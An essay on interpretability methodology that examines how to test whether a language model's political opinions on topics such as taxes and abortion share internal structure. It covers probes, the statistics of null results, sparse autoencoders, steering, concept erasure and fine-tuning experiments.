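Developers often train assistants to give balanced answers on political questions. A probe for the model's own lean needs both left-leaning and right-leaning answers, and a balanced assistant gives few of either.

Suppose a researcher writes 100 prompts meant to draw out left-leaning answers about abortion and 100 meant to draw out right-leaning ones. Along a shared opinion direction, the model's activations for left-leaning and right-leaning answers differ by 3, with noise of standard deviation 1, and those for neutral answers lie halfway between. If the model takes the intended side every time, the direction separates the two sets of prompts with an AUC of 0.98. If it takes the intended side on one prompt in ten and stays neutral on the rest, the AUC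 is 0.57, which is less than two standard errors from chance. The second experiment would probably end in a null result, even though the direction is the same.

Neutral answers can also hide the effects of steering, as in the Mistral 7B example about taxing the rich. Llama 3 8B tended to be neutral when Hu and colleagues asked for political opinions, and when they steered it against the lean of the statement in the prompt, the word "neutral" became more likely. Neutrality is mainly a problem when researchers are looking for the model's own lean. A model that refuses to take sides on abortion may still represent which side a text is on, so a probe for the text's side could work well.

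Neutrality may weaken a model's answers more than it changes their direction. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to act as a centrist, it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of economic items, down from 61%. The share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%, and the share of libertarian answers on social items stayed at about 70%. A researcher can therefore keep more of the signal by making the model choose an option and comparing the probabilities of all the options. The instruction is only a rough stand-in for neutrality that comes from training, and forcing a choice may produce a lean that the model would not show in free text.

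Varied personas can also restore the missing variation. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, 200,000 invented character descriptions with no added political labels spread the answers of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models over 14% to 35% of the political compass, and those of models with at least 70 billion parameters over as much as 49%. A probe would then find the character's political lean rather than the model's, but the experiment could still show whether the model can connect views on taxes with views on abortion.

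### A minimum search grid and its cost

Given all these ways to miss a shared direction, a reasonable search would cover at least the following combinations.

| Choice | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|
| Layer | Eight evenly spaced depths, with both topics at the same layer each time |
| Token | The last token of the text or question, the average over its tokens, and the last token before the answer |
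| Prompt | Statements to read, statements to judge, multiple-choice questions with shuffled options, and open questions under varied personas |
| Model version | The base model and the chat model |

The grid should include the base model because training a model as an assistant can change what its representations share, as Ying and colleagues found with sycophantic lies, and because a base model has had less training in neutrality. Base models follow instructions less reliably, so the prompts should also work as plain text for the model to continue.

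The grid contains 8 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 192 combinations, and searching them all makes false positives likely. With 100 left and 100 right abortion texts, the standard error of an AUC near chance is 0.041. If nothing transferred and the 192 tests were independent, about ten would be significant at the 5% level, and the highest AUC would be around 0.61. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, a researcher would have to ignore every AUC between 0.35 and 0.65. A real but modest transfer AUC of 0.61 would then usually be missed. With 1,000 texts per side, the range to ignore shrinks to 0.45–0.55.

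Choosing the layer with the best score can make a probe look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 12B for the professor hint on GPQA questions, and the best one, at layer 15, had an AUC of 0.61 on 139 test questions. The model has 48 layers, and if their scores were independent, the best of 48 useless probes would also reach about 0.61 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the best score expected by chance is lower, but layer 15 may still have come out best largely by luck. The team used the same questions to choose the layer and to report its score, and describes the method as weak.

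Shuffling the labels accounts for the overlap between the tests. The researcher randomly reassigns "left" and "right" within each topic, reruns the whole grid and records the AUC furthest from 0.5, then repeats this several hundred times. A result from the true labels counts only if its AUC is further from 0.5 than 95% of the recorded AUCs. Alternatively, the researcher can search the grid with half of the texts and test only the best combination on the other half. This needs no correction for 192 tests, but it works only if the first half is large enough to identify the right combination.

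## How much should a failed search lower confidence that shared structure exists?

A failed search is evidence against shared structure, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find the structure if it existed. Failing to find a direction linking opinions on taxes and abortion should lower our confidence a lot if the search would almost certainly have found one, but hardly at all if it would probably have missed it.

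*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) criticises medical trials that reported "no difference" after testing too few patients. One trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. Even if the treatments differed by as much as the researchers thought worth detecting, the trial had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

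If finding a shared direction would raise our confidence that one exists, failing to find one must lower it at least slightly. So the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", though a sound warning about weak studies, isn't literally true. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in a passage quoted by Econlib, and adds that the absence of an observation can be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce that observation.

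### Updating on a null result

Three numbers determine the update: the prior (our confidence before the search), the search's sensitivity, and its false-alarm rate, which is the probability that it reports shared structure when there is none. By Bayes' rule,

confidence after a null result = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

With a prior of 0.6, a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the probability that shared structure exists after a failed search is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.38), or 0.44. If the sensitivity is 0.95, the probability is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.38), or 0.07. The table gives the probability for other values, with the false-alarm rate still at 0.05.

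| Sensitivity | Prior of 0.2 | Prior of 0.6 | Prior of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The bleeding trial belongs in the first row. At the usual 5% threshold, a significant result was equally likely whether or not a real difference existed, so the null result should not have changed anyone's confidence that one did.

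Counting failures can also be misleading. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, but the combined results of all 24 showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. If each trial had a 20% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of a false alarm, five successes and 19 failures would be about 39 times as likely with a real benefit as without one. Researchers should therefore pool the estimates from several small searches for shared opinion structure instead of counting how many searches failed.

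Reporting a confidence interval makes a weak search easier to recognise. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise the conclusion that an operation was ineffective, because the study's interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk. A transfer AUC of 0.52 on 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing texts about abortion has a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.60, so a modest shared direction could easily produce that result.

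### Two searches with the same blind spot

If two searches each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and their errors are independent, both will miss a real shared direction a quarter of the time. Two null results then lower a prior of 0.6 to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.36), or 0.29.

Searches of the same model are rarely independent. Suppose a shared direction, if it exists, has an even chance of being readable at layer 20, and two methods both search only that layer. If both would find it when it is readable there and miss it otherwise, the second search will fail whenever the first does. As long as the researcher keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 0.05, two null results leave confidence at 0.44, the same as one, and twenty more such methods at layer 20 would not lower it further.

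Searches that use the same texts, labels or kind of readout can fail for the same reason, so a second failure may add little evidence. A transfer test and a covariance-weighted cosine are so closely related that failing both should lower confidence in shared structure only slightly more than failing one. A second search adds more evidence if it changes several things at once, for instance by steering instead of probing, at other layers and with texts from another source.

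### Measuring sensitivity by planting a direction

A researcher can estimate a search's sensitivity by adding a shared direction of known strength to real activations and checking how often the search finds it. Suppose y is +1 for a left text and −1 for a right one, and D is the measured left–right difference for the text's topic. Each activation h then becomes

h′ = h − (y/2)·D + (y/2)·(a·g + b·s)

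The first change removes the topic's original left–right difference. The second adds a new difference, with a component of length a along the shared direction g and one of length b along the topic's own direction s. The researcher then runs the original search with the same settings, repeats this for several hundred choices of g and s, and plots the detection rate against a.

The next table shows what such a curve might look like, using the formula for transfer between mixed directions with b = 3 and noise of standard deviation 1. The search trains on taxes and succeeds if the AUC on abortion differs from 0.5 at the 5% significance level.

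| Length of the shared part | Detection rate with 100 abortion texts per side | With 1,000 per side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 98% |
| 1 | 58% | over 99% |
| 1.25 | 91% | over 99% |

The calculation assumes that the researcher knows the tax vector exactly. Noise in the estimated vector would lower the detection rates.

A search is more likely to detect a strong shared direction than a weak one, so a failed search should lower confidence in a strong one more. With 100 texts per side, a null result lowers a prior of 0.6 to 0.40 for a shared part of length 1, but only to 0.59 for a shared part of length 0.5.

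The test would overstate the probe's sensitivity if g were chosen at random. A random g would lie mostly in directions where real activations hardly vary, so a trained probe would find it easily because there is little noise to hide it. It would be more realistic to take g from the difference between the activations on two randomly chosen texts.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses a similar approach to test methods for finding interactions in models' answers under different personas. An interaction is an effect of a combination of traits that is more than the sum of their separate effects. The benchmark uses the answers of three real models to build datasets with no interactions, then shifts the answers of a few groups by a known amount in some of them. In the unshifted datasets, every detection is a false positive. A search for shared opinion structure also needs to be tested on data without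 that structure, because a high false-positive rate weakens null results too. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, a null result lowers the probability that the structure exists only from 0.6 to 0.52.

Searches that intervene on the model can also produce false positives. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models, some spread over 128 existing neurons. The pathways stayed inactive on ordinary test prompts until an intervention pushed later activations outside their normal range. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had worked through them. On a task about gender, a method that learns which part of an activation to swap between prompts achieved most of its successes through three of the four kinds of planted pathway. It still reported success when the researchers excluded the part that controlled the answer.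 A steering test could likewise seem to find a link between opinions on taxes and abortion by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts.

Fine-tuning allows a more natural test. A researcher could train one copy of a model so that a single nonsense word in the prompt moves its answers on both taxes and abortion to the left, and another copy so that each topic has its own word. A good search should find the link in the first copy but not the second. The researcher controls the model's behaviour but not how its activations represent the link, so the test may include forms that nobody thought to plant. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a more controlled option, compiling a simple program directly into a model's weights. A researcher could use this to build the circuit in which an early variable sets the model's lean on both topics through separate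 directions.

### Sparse autoencoders tested on known features

Tests with known features show that some SAEs can find far more of them than others. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial datasets, all 3,200 features were equally common. The top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, so that measure gave little sign that it had missed nearly all the features. Suppose a general political lean, if it existed, would be like one of these features. Failing to find it with the top-k SAE would then be almost conclusive evidence that it didn't exist, but the same failure with BatchTopK would be almost worthless as evidence.

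In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial data more realistic by including correlated features and features that occur only with a more general one. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. When they used each latent to detect its closest feature, the best SAE design had an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features. F1 measures how well a latent or probe sorts examples, not the chance of finding a feature, but the gap is another reason to treat a failed probe as stronger evidence that a feature is absent than a failed dictionary search. Every planted feature was a linear direction, which is the case SAEs are designed for, so real models are probably harder.

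Political lean may also be a difficult case because a political text may activate a general lean along with its topic, style, source and many other features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that SAEs fully recover the true features only when very few are active at once, and supports this with artificial data.

When a search finds no general latent, the SAE may not have learned one, or the search may have missed it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a perfect dictionary, whose latents match the planted features exactly, as a control. A researcher studying politics could plant a shared direction, add a latent for it to the dictionary by hand, and run the usual search. If the search misses that latent, its failure to find a general latent in the trained SAE is not evidence about the SAE or the model.

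A search that limits false discoveries can still miss real features. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for latents in Pythia 70M that track whether a film review is positive. He gave each latent an artificial copy with similar correlations but no link to the labels, then selected the latents that were clearly more useful than their copies. The method aims to keep false discoveries to 10% of the latents selected. It selected 129 of 512, and Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal. That conclusion requires knowing how often the method misses a real signal, which he did not measure. He also tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, so the search could not find a signal in the other 98%.

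### What a planted direction leaves uncovered

A detection curve measures sensitivity only to the kind of structure the researcher planted. Suppose a search finds 95% of planted linear directions, but the researcher thinks that natural shared structure, if it exists, has only an even chance of taking that form at that layer. If the search reports the other forms only by false alarm, 5% of the time, its overall sensitivity is

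0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50

A null result then lowers the probability that shared structure exists from 0.6 to 0.44. If the 95% were the search's full sensitivity, the probability would fall to 0.07.

The researcher can reduce this gap by planting other forms, such as an axis whose sign reverses between topics, and measuring a detection rate for each. But the researcher must still judge how likely natural structure is to take each form. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge a similar limit in their benchmark, which may omit "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to model. The measured detection rates are therefore best reported separately from the guess about how likely each form is, so that readers who disagree with the guess can redo the calculation.

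### Steering morality and measuring politics

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report a failure that shows how hard it can be to judge sensitivity. They studied 14 models using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they built a difference-of-means vector from about 200 short scenarios. When applied at the layer where each worked best, these vectors moved answers on a moral questionnaire as intended in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

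They then tested whether moral steering also affects politics. In people, concern for authority tends to go with conservatism, so they steered each model from authority towards care and expected it to describe itself as more liberal. The political test was a single question with answers from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). A second questionnaire measured broader personal values, such as tradition and concern for others, and they predicted whether each of its six scores would rise or fall.

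Each value score moved in the predicted direction in 10 or 11 of the 14 models, but the political score did so in only four. In the main text, Yu and colleagues nonetheless report that political ideology shifted in line with theory. In the appendix, they attribute the weak political result to the noise of a single question and to training that discourages assistants from stating a political position. The slopes in the table show how the political score changed with steering strength, and theory predicts that they will be negative.

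| Models | Value scores that moved as predicted, out of 6 | Slope of the political score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, base | 6, 6, 6 | −0.68, −0.59, −0.67 |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 6 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, base | 6, 6 | +0.16, +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 6 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, assistant | 6 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, assistant | 5, 5, 3 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
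| Qwen3 30B, base and assistant | 1, 2 | +0.15, +0.14 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0 | +0.09 |

Trained reticence could plausibly explain the four slopes of zero, which all come from assistants. The three Qwen2.5 base models moved strongly in the predicted direction, but their assistant versions did not move at all. If an assistant puts almost all its probability on one answer, steering may not visibly change the score. Yu and colleagues did not check whether a vector built from political texts could change the score. Without that positive control, the zeros are very weak evidence that morality and politics are separate in these models.

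Reticence can't explain why the political score moved the wrong way in the four base models, since they had no assistant training. In two of them, Qwen3 and Mistral, the same vector also failed on most or all of the value scores, so it may not have worked. The two Llama base models are the strongest evidence against a link, because the vector moved all six value scores as predicted but the political score the wrong way.

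Random noise is also an unlikely explanation, because Yu and colleagues calculated the scores directly from the models' answer probabilities. But the political score comes from a single question, so if steering made Llama slightly more likely to choose high numbers, it would look more conservative. The team corrected the value scores for this kind of tendency by subtracting each model's average rating, which isn't possible with only one question. Reversing the scale would test this explanation. The steering layer might also matter, since the team chose it using the moral questionnaire and did not search for the layer that worked best on politics.

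Counting signs also ignores the size of the effects. The average slope across all 14 models is about −0.10, in the predicted direction, because the four successes were larger than any of the failures. But three of the four successes come from the Qwen2.5 family, so the average may not hold for other models.

Yu and colleagues explain another null result more convincingly. They used GPT-5.1 to label SAE latents, and it could not confidently link any of them to loyalty. They attribute this to the limited sample of 50,000 documents. They also have independent evidence that the models represent loyalty, because steering with the loyalty vector changed answers in all 14 models. They have no comparable evidence for a link to politics in the ten models where the political test failed.

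### Can a null result ever refute the hypothesis?

A critic could object that this reasoning makes the hypothesis of shared structure impossible to disprove. After any failed search, a believer could say the search wasn't sensitive enough, because a linear probe might miss nonlinear structure or the structure might be in a different layer.

No finite search can rule out the broad claim that taxes and abortion share some structure, in some form, somewhere in the model. A testable hypothesis must state in advance where the structure is, what form it takes and the smallest effect that would count. For example, it might state that a linear probe trained on five other topics at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B sorts abortion texts with an AUC of at least 0.60. If the search detects 95% of planted directions of that strength, a null result is strong evidence against this hypothesis, and it would be reasonable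 to reject it.

Rejecting one specific form of sharing does not necessarily settle whether any sharing exists. Suppose the prior of 0.6 consists of 0.4 for a linear direction at layer 16 and 0.2 for all other forms of sharing. The search detects the first with probability 0.95. If sharing takes another form, the search gives a positive result only by false alarm.

| Hypothesis | Before the search | After a null result |
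|---|---|---|
| Linear direction at layer 16 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Some other shared structure | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| No shared structure | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The other forms of sharing and the absence of sharing both become more likely, and the ratio between them stays at one to two. Someone who responds to the failure by proposing a nonlinear code can't keep the original confidence of 0.6. The new proposal starts with a probability of at most 0.32, which is the total left for all the other forms, and it needs its own search. Each sensitive search that fails lowers this limit for the next proposal.

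If a researcher attributes a failed search to low sensitivity, that explanation should also be testable. If the cause is the assistant's reticence, a political steering vector should also fail to move its answers. If the cause is a small sample, the search should often miss a planted direction of the expected strength. If these predictions turn out to be false, the null result should count in full against shared structure.

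### Should independence be the default?

The argument from parsimony is that a link between taxes and abortion is an extra claim about the model, so we should presume independence until there is evidence of one. This is a sensible rule for deciding who has to provide evidence. Without it, researchers could assume links among hundreds of topics and treat every failed search as inconclusive. Altman and Bland accept a similar rule in medicine, where it is usually reasonable not to adopt a new treatment without positive evidence.

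Simplicity does not clearly favour separate opinions in a language model, because one direction that covers 17 topics could be a simpler representation than 17 unrelated ones. Opinions on different topics also tend to go together in the text that models learn from, and fine-tuning on one political topic often changes answers on others. Both are reasons to start with a higher prior for shared structure than simplicity alone would suggest, though neither favours a single direction over other kinds.

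Parsimony can justify a low prior, but it can't make a search more sensitive. Suppose someone starts with a 0.2 probability that shared structure exists, and a search with a sensitivity of 0.5 fails to find it. The probability falls to 0.12. They can reasonably call sharing unlikely, but most of that confidence comes from the prior. The failed search only cuts the odds of sharing about in half, whatever the prior was.

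What to assume after a failed search also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Altman and Bland warn that a lack of evidence may not justify inaction where public health is at stake. Similarly, a developer who plans to fine-tune a model on tax policy should not assume that its answers on abortion will stay the same merely because a weak search found no link. Someone who wants to summarise a model's politics in a single left–right score risks treating separate topics as linked, and should assume they are separate until there is good evidence that one score can represent both.

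## What would establish that a model's opinions on two topics are independent?

A researcher can establish that a model's opinions on taxes and abortion are independent, but only for the models, prompts and ways of changing an opinion that they tested. They have to state these, along with the largest effect they would still count as negligible. They also have to say which kind of independence they mean, because two opinions can be independent in one sense and closely linked in another.

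### Four kinds of independence

- Statistical independence: across a stated range of personas and prompts, knowing the model's lean on taxes does not help to predict its lean on abortion.
- Geometric independence: at a stated layer, the tax direction and the abortion direction are at right angles.
- Causal independence: changing the lean on taxes at a stated place in the model leaves the lean on abortion alone, and the reverse.
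- Independence under training: fine-tuning the model on one topic does not change its answers on the other.

None of these guarantees the rest. Each row of the table describes a possible model that has one kind of independence and lacks another.

| How the model works | Independence it has | Independence it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The abortion lean copies the tax lean for half the personas and reverses it for the other half | Statistical | Causal |
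| The leans lie on perpendicular directions at layer 16, but layer 20 adds part of the tax lean to the abortion direction | Geometric, at layer 16 | Causal |
| A party cue in the prompt sets both leans, through separate later parts of the model | Causal, in those later parts | Statistical |
| A party cue sets both leans, and fine-tuning on taxes changes only the last step before the tax answer | Under training | Statistical |

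In the first row, personas who lean left on taxes are split evenly on abortion, so the two leans are uncorrelated, but reversing any one persona's tax lean would also reverse its abortion lean. Causally independent opinions can also have overlapping directions, for instance if left-leaning texts on both topics are less formal and later layers ignore formality. Training the model on one of two such opinions can still change the other, because it is enough for the prompts on both topics to share a neutral feature.

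### Do the two leans vary together?

To test for statistical independence, a researcher can have the model answer questions on both topics as several hundred personas without political labels, then correlate the personas' leanings on one topic with their leanings on the other.

Opinions on two topics can have zero correlation and still be dependent. For example, outspoken personas might have strong views on both topics, in either direction, while reserved ones have weak views on both. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a broader measure of whether any function of one variable correlates with any function of the other. Given unlimited data and a suitable family of functions, this measure is zero only if the variables are fully independent. With a finite sample, the functions have to be smooth, because a complicated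 enough function will make unrelated variables appear correlated. So even this measure depends on an assumption about the form of the dependence.

The broader measure would also show no link in the first row of the table, where the leans are statistically independent. The link appears only after the researcher sorts the personas into those who copy the tax lean and those who reverse it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example with coin flips. So the researcher also needs to know whether the leans are independent among personas who are alike in other respects, which statisticians call conditional independence.

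*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves a limit on testing conditional independence when the personas differ on a continuous variable, such as the activations that represent them. If a test raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, whatever conditionally independent data it receives, then it will also detect any real dependence no more than 5% of the time. This is because a continuous variable could hold a complete record of both leans in its later decimal places. The leans would then be conditionally independent given that variable, and no finite sample can rule that out.

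A useful test of independence needs assumptions. Shah and Peters suggest predicting the lean on each topic from the persona's features, then checking whether the prediction errors correlate. The test is valid if the predictions are accurate enough. With 1,000 personas, the product of the two mean squared errors, excluding unavoidable noise, should be well below 0.001. But the test can miss a dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

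Shah and Peters also note two exceptions to this limit. If the personas fall into a few distinct groups, the researcher can run an ordinary independence test within each group, shuffling one set of answers many times to get a correct false-alarm rate. The limit also doesn't apply if the researcher knows how one of the variables depends on the persona. A researcher who sets the tax lean by flipping a coin for each prompt knows this exactly, and can test whether the abortion answers depend on the coin, however complicated the personas are. This is a strong reason to intervene on the model instead of only observing it.

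### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

Ablating a unit vector v from an activation h does not change h's component along a perpendicular direction r at the same layer, since r · (h − (v · h)v) = r · h. It can still change the component along r in later layers. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this with two perpendicular directions that both affect whether a model declines a request. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

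They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. When they added this requirement to the training that finds the directions, they found pairs that came close to meeting it.

This standard is better than checking for a right angle at one layer, but it doesn't establish that the model's answers are independent. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found barely affected each other's representation, yet they all affected refusal. Similarly, a tax direction and an abortion direction could have little effect on each other's representation while the tax direction still influenced abortion answers by some other path.

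### Changing one lean and measuring both

A crossed intervention changes the model's lean on one topic, then on the other, and measures both leans each time. A researcher might steer with the tax vector and then with the abortion vector, or patch in activations from an answer with the opposite lean. These invented results show why both interventions are needed.

| Intervention | Shift in tax answers | Shift in abortion answers |
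|---|---|---|
| Tax vector | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Abortion vector | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The second row shows that the abortion lean influences tax answers, although the first row alone suggests that the topics are separate. Perhaps a later neuron reads the abortion direction and writes to the tax direction.

A prompt about abortion may not contain a lean on taxes, so adding the tax vector to it tests only whether abortion answers respond to the tax direction at all. To test whether a changed lean on taxes carries over to abortion, the researcher needs a prompt in which the same speaker addresses both topics. The researcher should change the activations but keep the text about taxes the same, because otherwise the model may adjust its abortion answer simply to fit what it has just written.

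Testing for independence requires deciding in advance how small a shift must be to count as negligible. When Zhang and colleagues patched the neurons specific to one topic, the model's opinions on the other topics also shifted slightly, which they attribute to a slight overlap between topics in the dataset. Without a margin fixed in advance, readers can disagree about whether such a shift is negligible or is spillover.

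### How an intervention can hide a link

Later layers can offset an intervention. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that after they ablated one attention layer, another could compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour in several models but calls it imperfect and noisy.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating parts are already at work before any ablation. They had four assistant models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal therefore weakened their opposition, which looked like a repair. They had selected components whose outputs favour or suppress words for true and false, so the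 share that oppose the signal may differ among other components.

Steering a model with a tax vector can leave its abortion answer almost unchanged because two effects cancel. Suppose the vector pushes the answer left by 0.30 along one path and right by 0.27 along another. The net shift is only 0.03, even though the topics are closely connected inside the model. A change that affected only one path would reveal the connection. To check for cancellation, the researcher can repeat the steering while holding later components at their ordinary values, one group at a time.

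The size of the intervention also matters. Ahmad and colleagues measure it on a scale where +1 is a neuron's ordinary value, −1 is its value on the opposite prompt and 0 is halfway between. Many ablations set a neuron to zero or to its average, which could be anywhere on this scale. Responses were close to linear between −1 and +1 and levelled off beyond −1. Researchers using a tax vector should therefore move activations in several steps between their typical left and right values. Moving them further may miss a link because the response has levelled off, or create one by disrupting the model.

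A link between two topics can also be hard to detect when the model already gives an answer a probability near 0 or 1. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of a left-leaning abortion answer by 0.5. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.38, but one that starts at 0.993 falls only to 0.989. The researcher should record log-odds as well as probabilities and include questions on which the model is undecided.

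Finally, an intervention can come after an earlier variable has set the model's leanings on both topics. A causal claim therefore has to state which layers the researcher intervened on, and these should include early layers.

### Erasing the lean on taxes

Steering adds or changes a lean, whereas concept erasure tries to remove it. If a researcher erases a model's lean on taxes and its answers on abortion still lean the same way, those answers probably do not depend on what was erased.

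*LEACE* (2023) introduces the standard linear method for erasing a concept from a model's activations. It proves that no linear classifier can predict whether a text leans left or right better than a constant guess if and only if left and right texts have the same average activation. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. To erase lean on taxes, it rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the one direction that correlates with the lean, and undoes the rescaling. To erase a concept from the whole model, the researcher fits a new eraser at each layer in turn, because each erasure changes what later layers receive.

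The team tested this on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In LLaMA 7B, erasing them raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69, so general damage can't explain the rise. An older linear method raised the error to 3.24, which the team thinks is because it damaged other information more. The team says its procedure still needs tests on much narrower concepts, which would include lean on taxes.

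Linear erasure methods such as LEACE can leave nonlinear information in place. Suppose left-leaning texts about taxes lie at −2 or +2 along some direction and right-leaning ones lie at −1 or +1, with each sign equally likely. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, yet distance from 0 separates them perfectly. If the model's answers about abortion depended on that distance, they would lean the same way after the erasure as before, and would seem independent of its opinion on taxes.

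Nonlinear erasure closes some of this gap but can damage other content. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) erased gender from representations of short biographies. At one strong setting, a probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 54.1%, about chance, but accuracy on the person's occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. When they erased a label for African-American or standard American English from representations of tweets, accuracy on that label fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, while accuracy on sentiment fell only from 75.8% to 70.2%. Part of the difference may arise because gender and occupation are correlated, whereas the tweets were balanced so that their two labels were unrelated. The two tests also used different language models.

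He and colleagues prove that correlated labels cause a problem even for linear erasure. So if texts' political leans on taxes and abortion are correlated, erasing the tax lean must either destroy the linear signal for the abortion lean or leave the tax lean readable among texts with the same position on abortion.

If writers' opinions on two topics are correlated, a model's representations of those opinions can seem linked even when they are independent. Suppose the model represents lean on taxes along a direction t and lean on abortion along a perpendicular direction a, with left and right 4 apart on each and noise of standard deviation 1. In 90% of the texts, the writer leans the same way on both topics. The direction that correlates with lean on taxes is then t + 0.8a, so erasing it also removes much of a. The AUC for lean on abortion falls from 0.998 to 0.73, even though t and a are perpendicular.

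The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of all four combinations of positions, so that erasure removes only t. If texts that are left-wing on taxes and right-wing on abortion are too rare for that, a researcher can use He and colleagues' version of LEACE, which removes the tax signal within each abortion position. It has been tested only on images. On chest X-rays, where the two labels were strongly correlated, it avoided most of the harm that ordinary LEACE did to the second label.

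More elaborate methods have the same problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) guarantees complete nonlinear erasure, but assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of what is erased. For taxes and abortion, the researcher is trying to find out whether that independence holds.

The researcher must also look at the model's answers. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports that newly trained probes had accuracies of 0.66 to 0.73 after LEACE, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 after removing a random direction. The experiment generated no responses after the erasure, so it does not show whether the model's behaviour changed. Testing an unrelated ability helps detect general damage. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erased syntax and then tested word-by-word translation,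 which needs no syntax. Performance on that task got only slightly worse.

### Crossed fine-tuning

To test for independence under training, a researcher can fine-tune some copies of a model to the left on taxes and others to the right, then measure their opinions on abortion. The researcher can then train on abortion and measure opinions on taxes. Half the difference between the left-trained and right-trained copies on the untrained topic measures the spillover, excluding changes that training in either direction would cause. Training several copies on the same data in different random orders shows how much difference arises by chance.

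Training on both topics at once gives a more sensitive test. Some copies of the model learn to lean the same way on both topics, and others learn to lean left on one and right on the other. In the earlier example with three coordinates, a tax prompt is x = (1, 1, 0) and an abortion prompt is u = (1, 0, 1). A training step towards the left on both topics moves the weights by η(x + u), which changes the tax answer by 3η. A step towards the left on taxes and the right on abortion moves them by η(x − u), which changes the tax answer by only η. The model therefore learns matching leans three times as fast as opposing ones. If the prompts shared nothing, the two speeds would be equal.

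A ratio near 1 would be good evidence of independence for that training method. Other methods might still cause spillover, particularly if they train for longer or reward whole conversations instead of single answers. A ratio well above 1 would show that the topics are linked under training, but it would not identify what links them, which in this example is only the neutral request for a political view.

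### How small is small enough?

The results of these tests will rarely be exactly zero. Exact independence is implausible in most current transformers because each layer rescales the activation to a standard size before using it. Adding a tax vector that is perpendicular to the activation and 20% as long therefore shrinks every other component by about 2%, including the lean on abortion.

A shift that does not differ significantly from zero doesn't establish independence either, because the study may have been too small to detect one, like the medical trials that Altman and Bland criticised. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that a statistical procedure can show that a difference is too small to matter, but can't confirm that it is exactly zero unless the entire population is measured.

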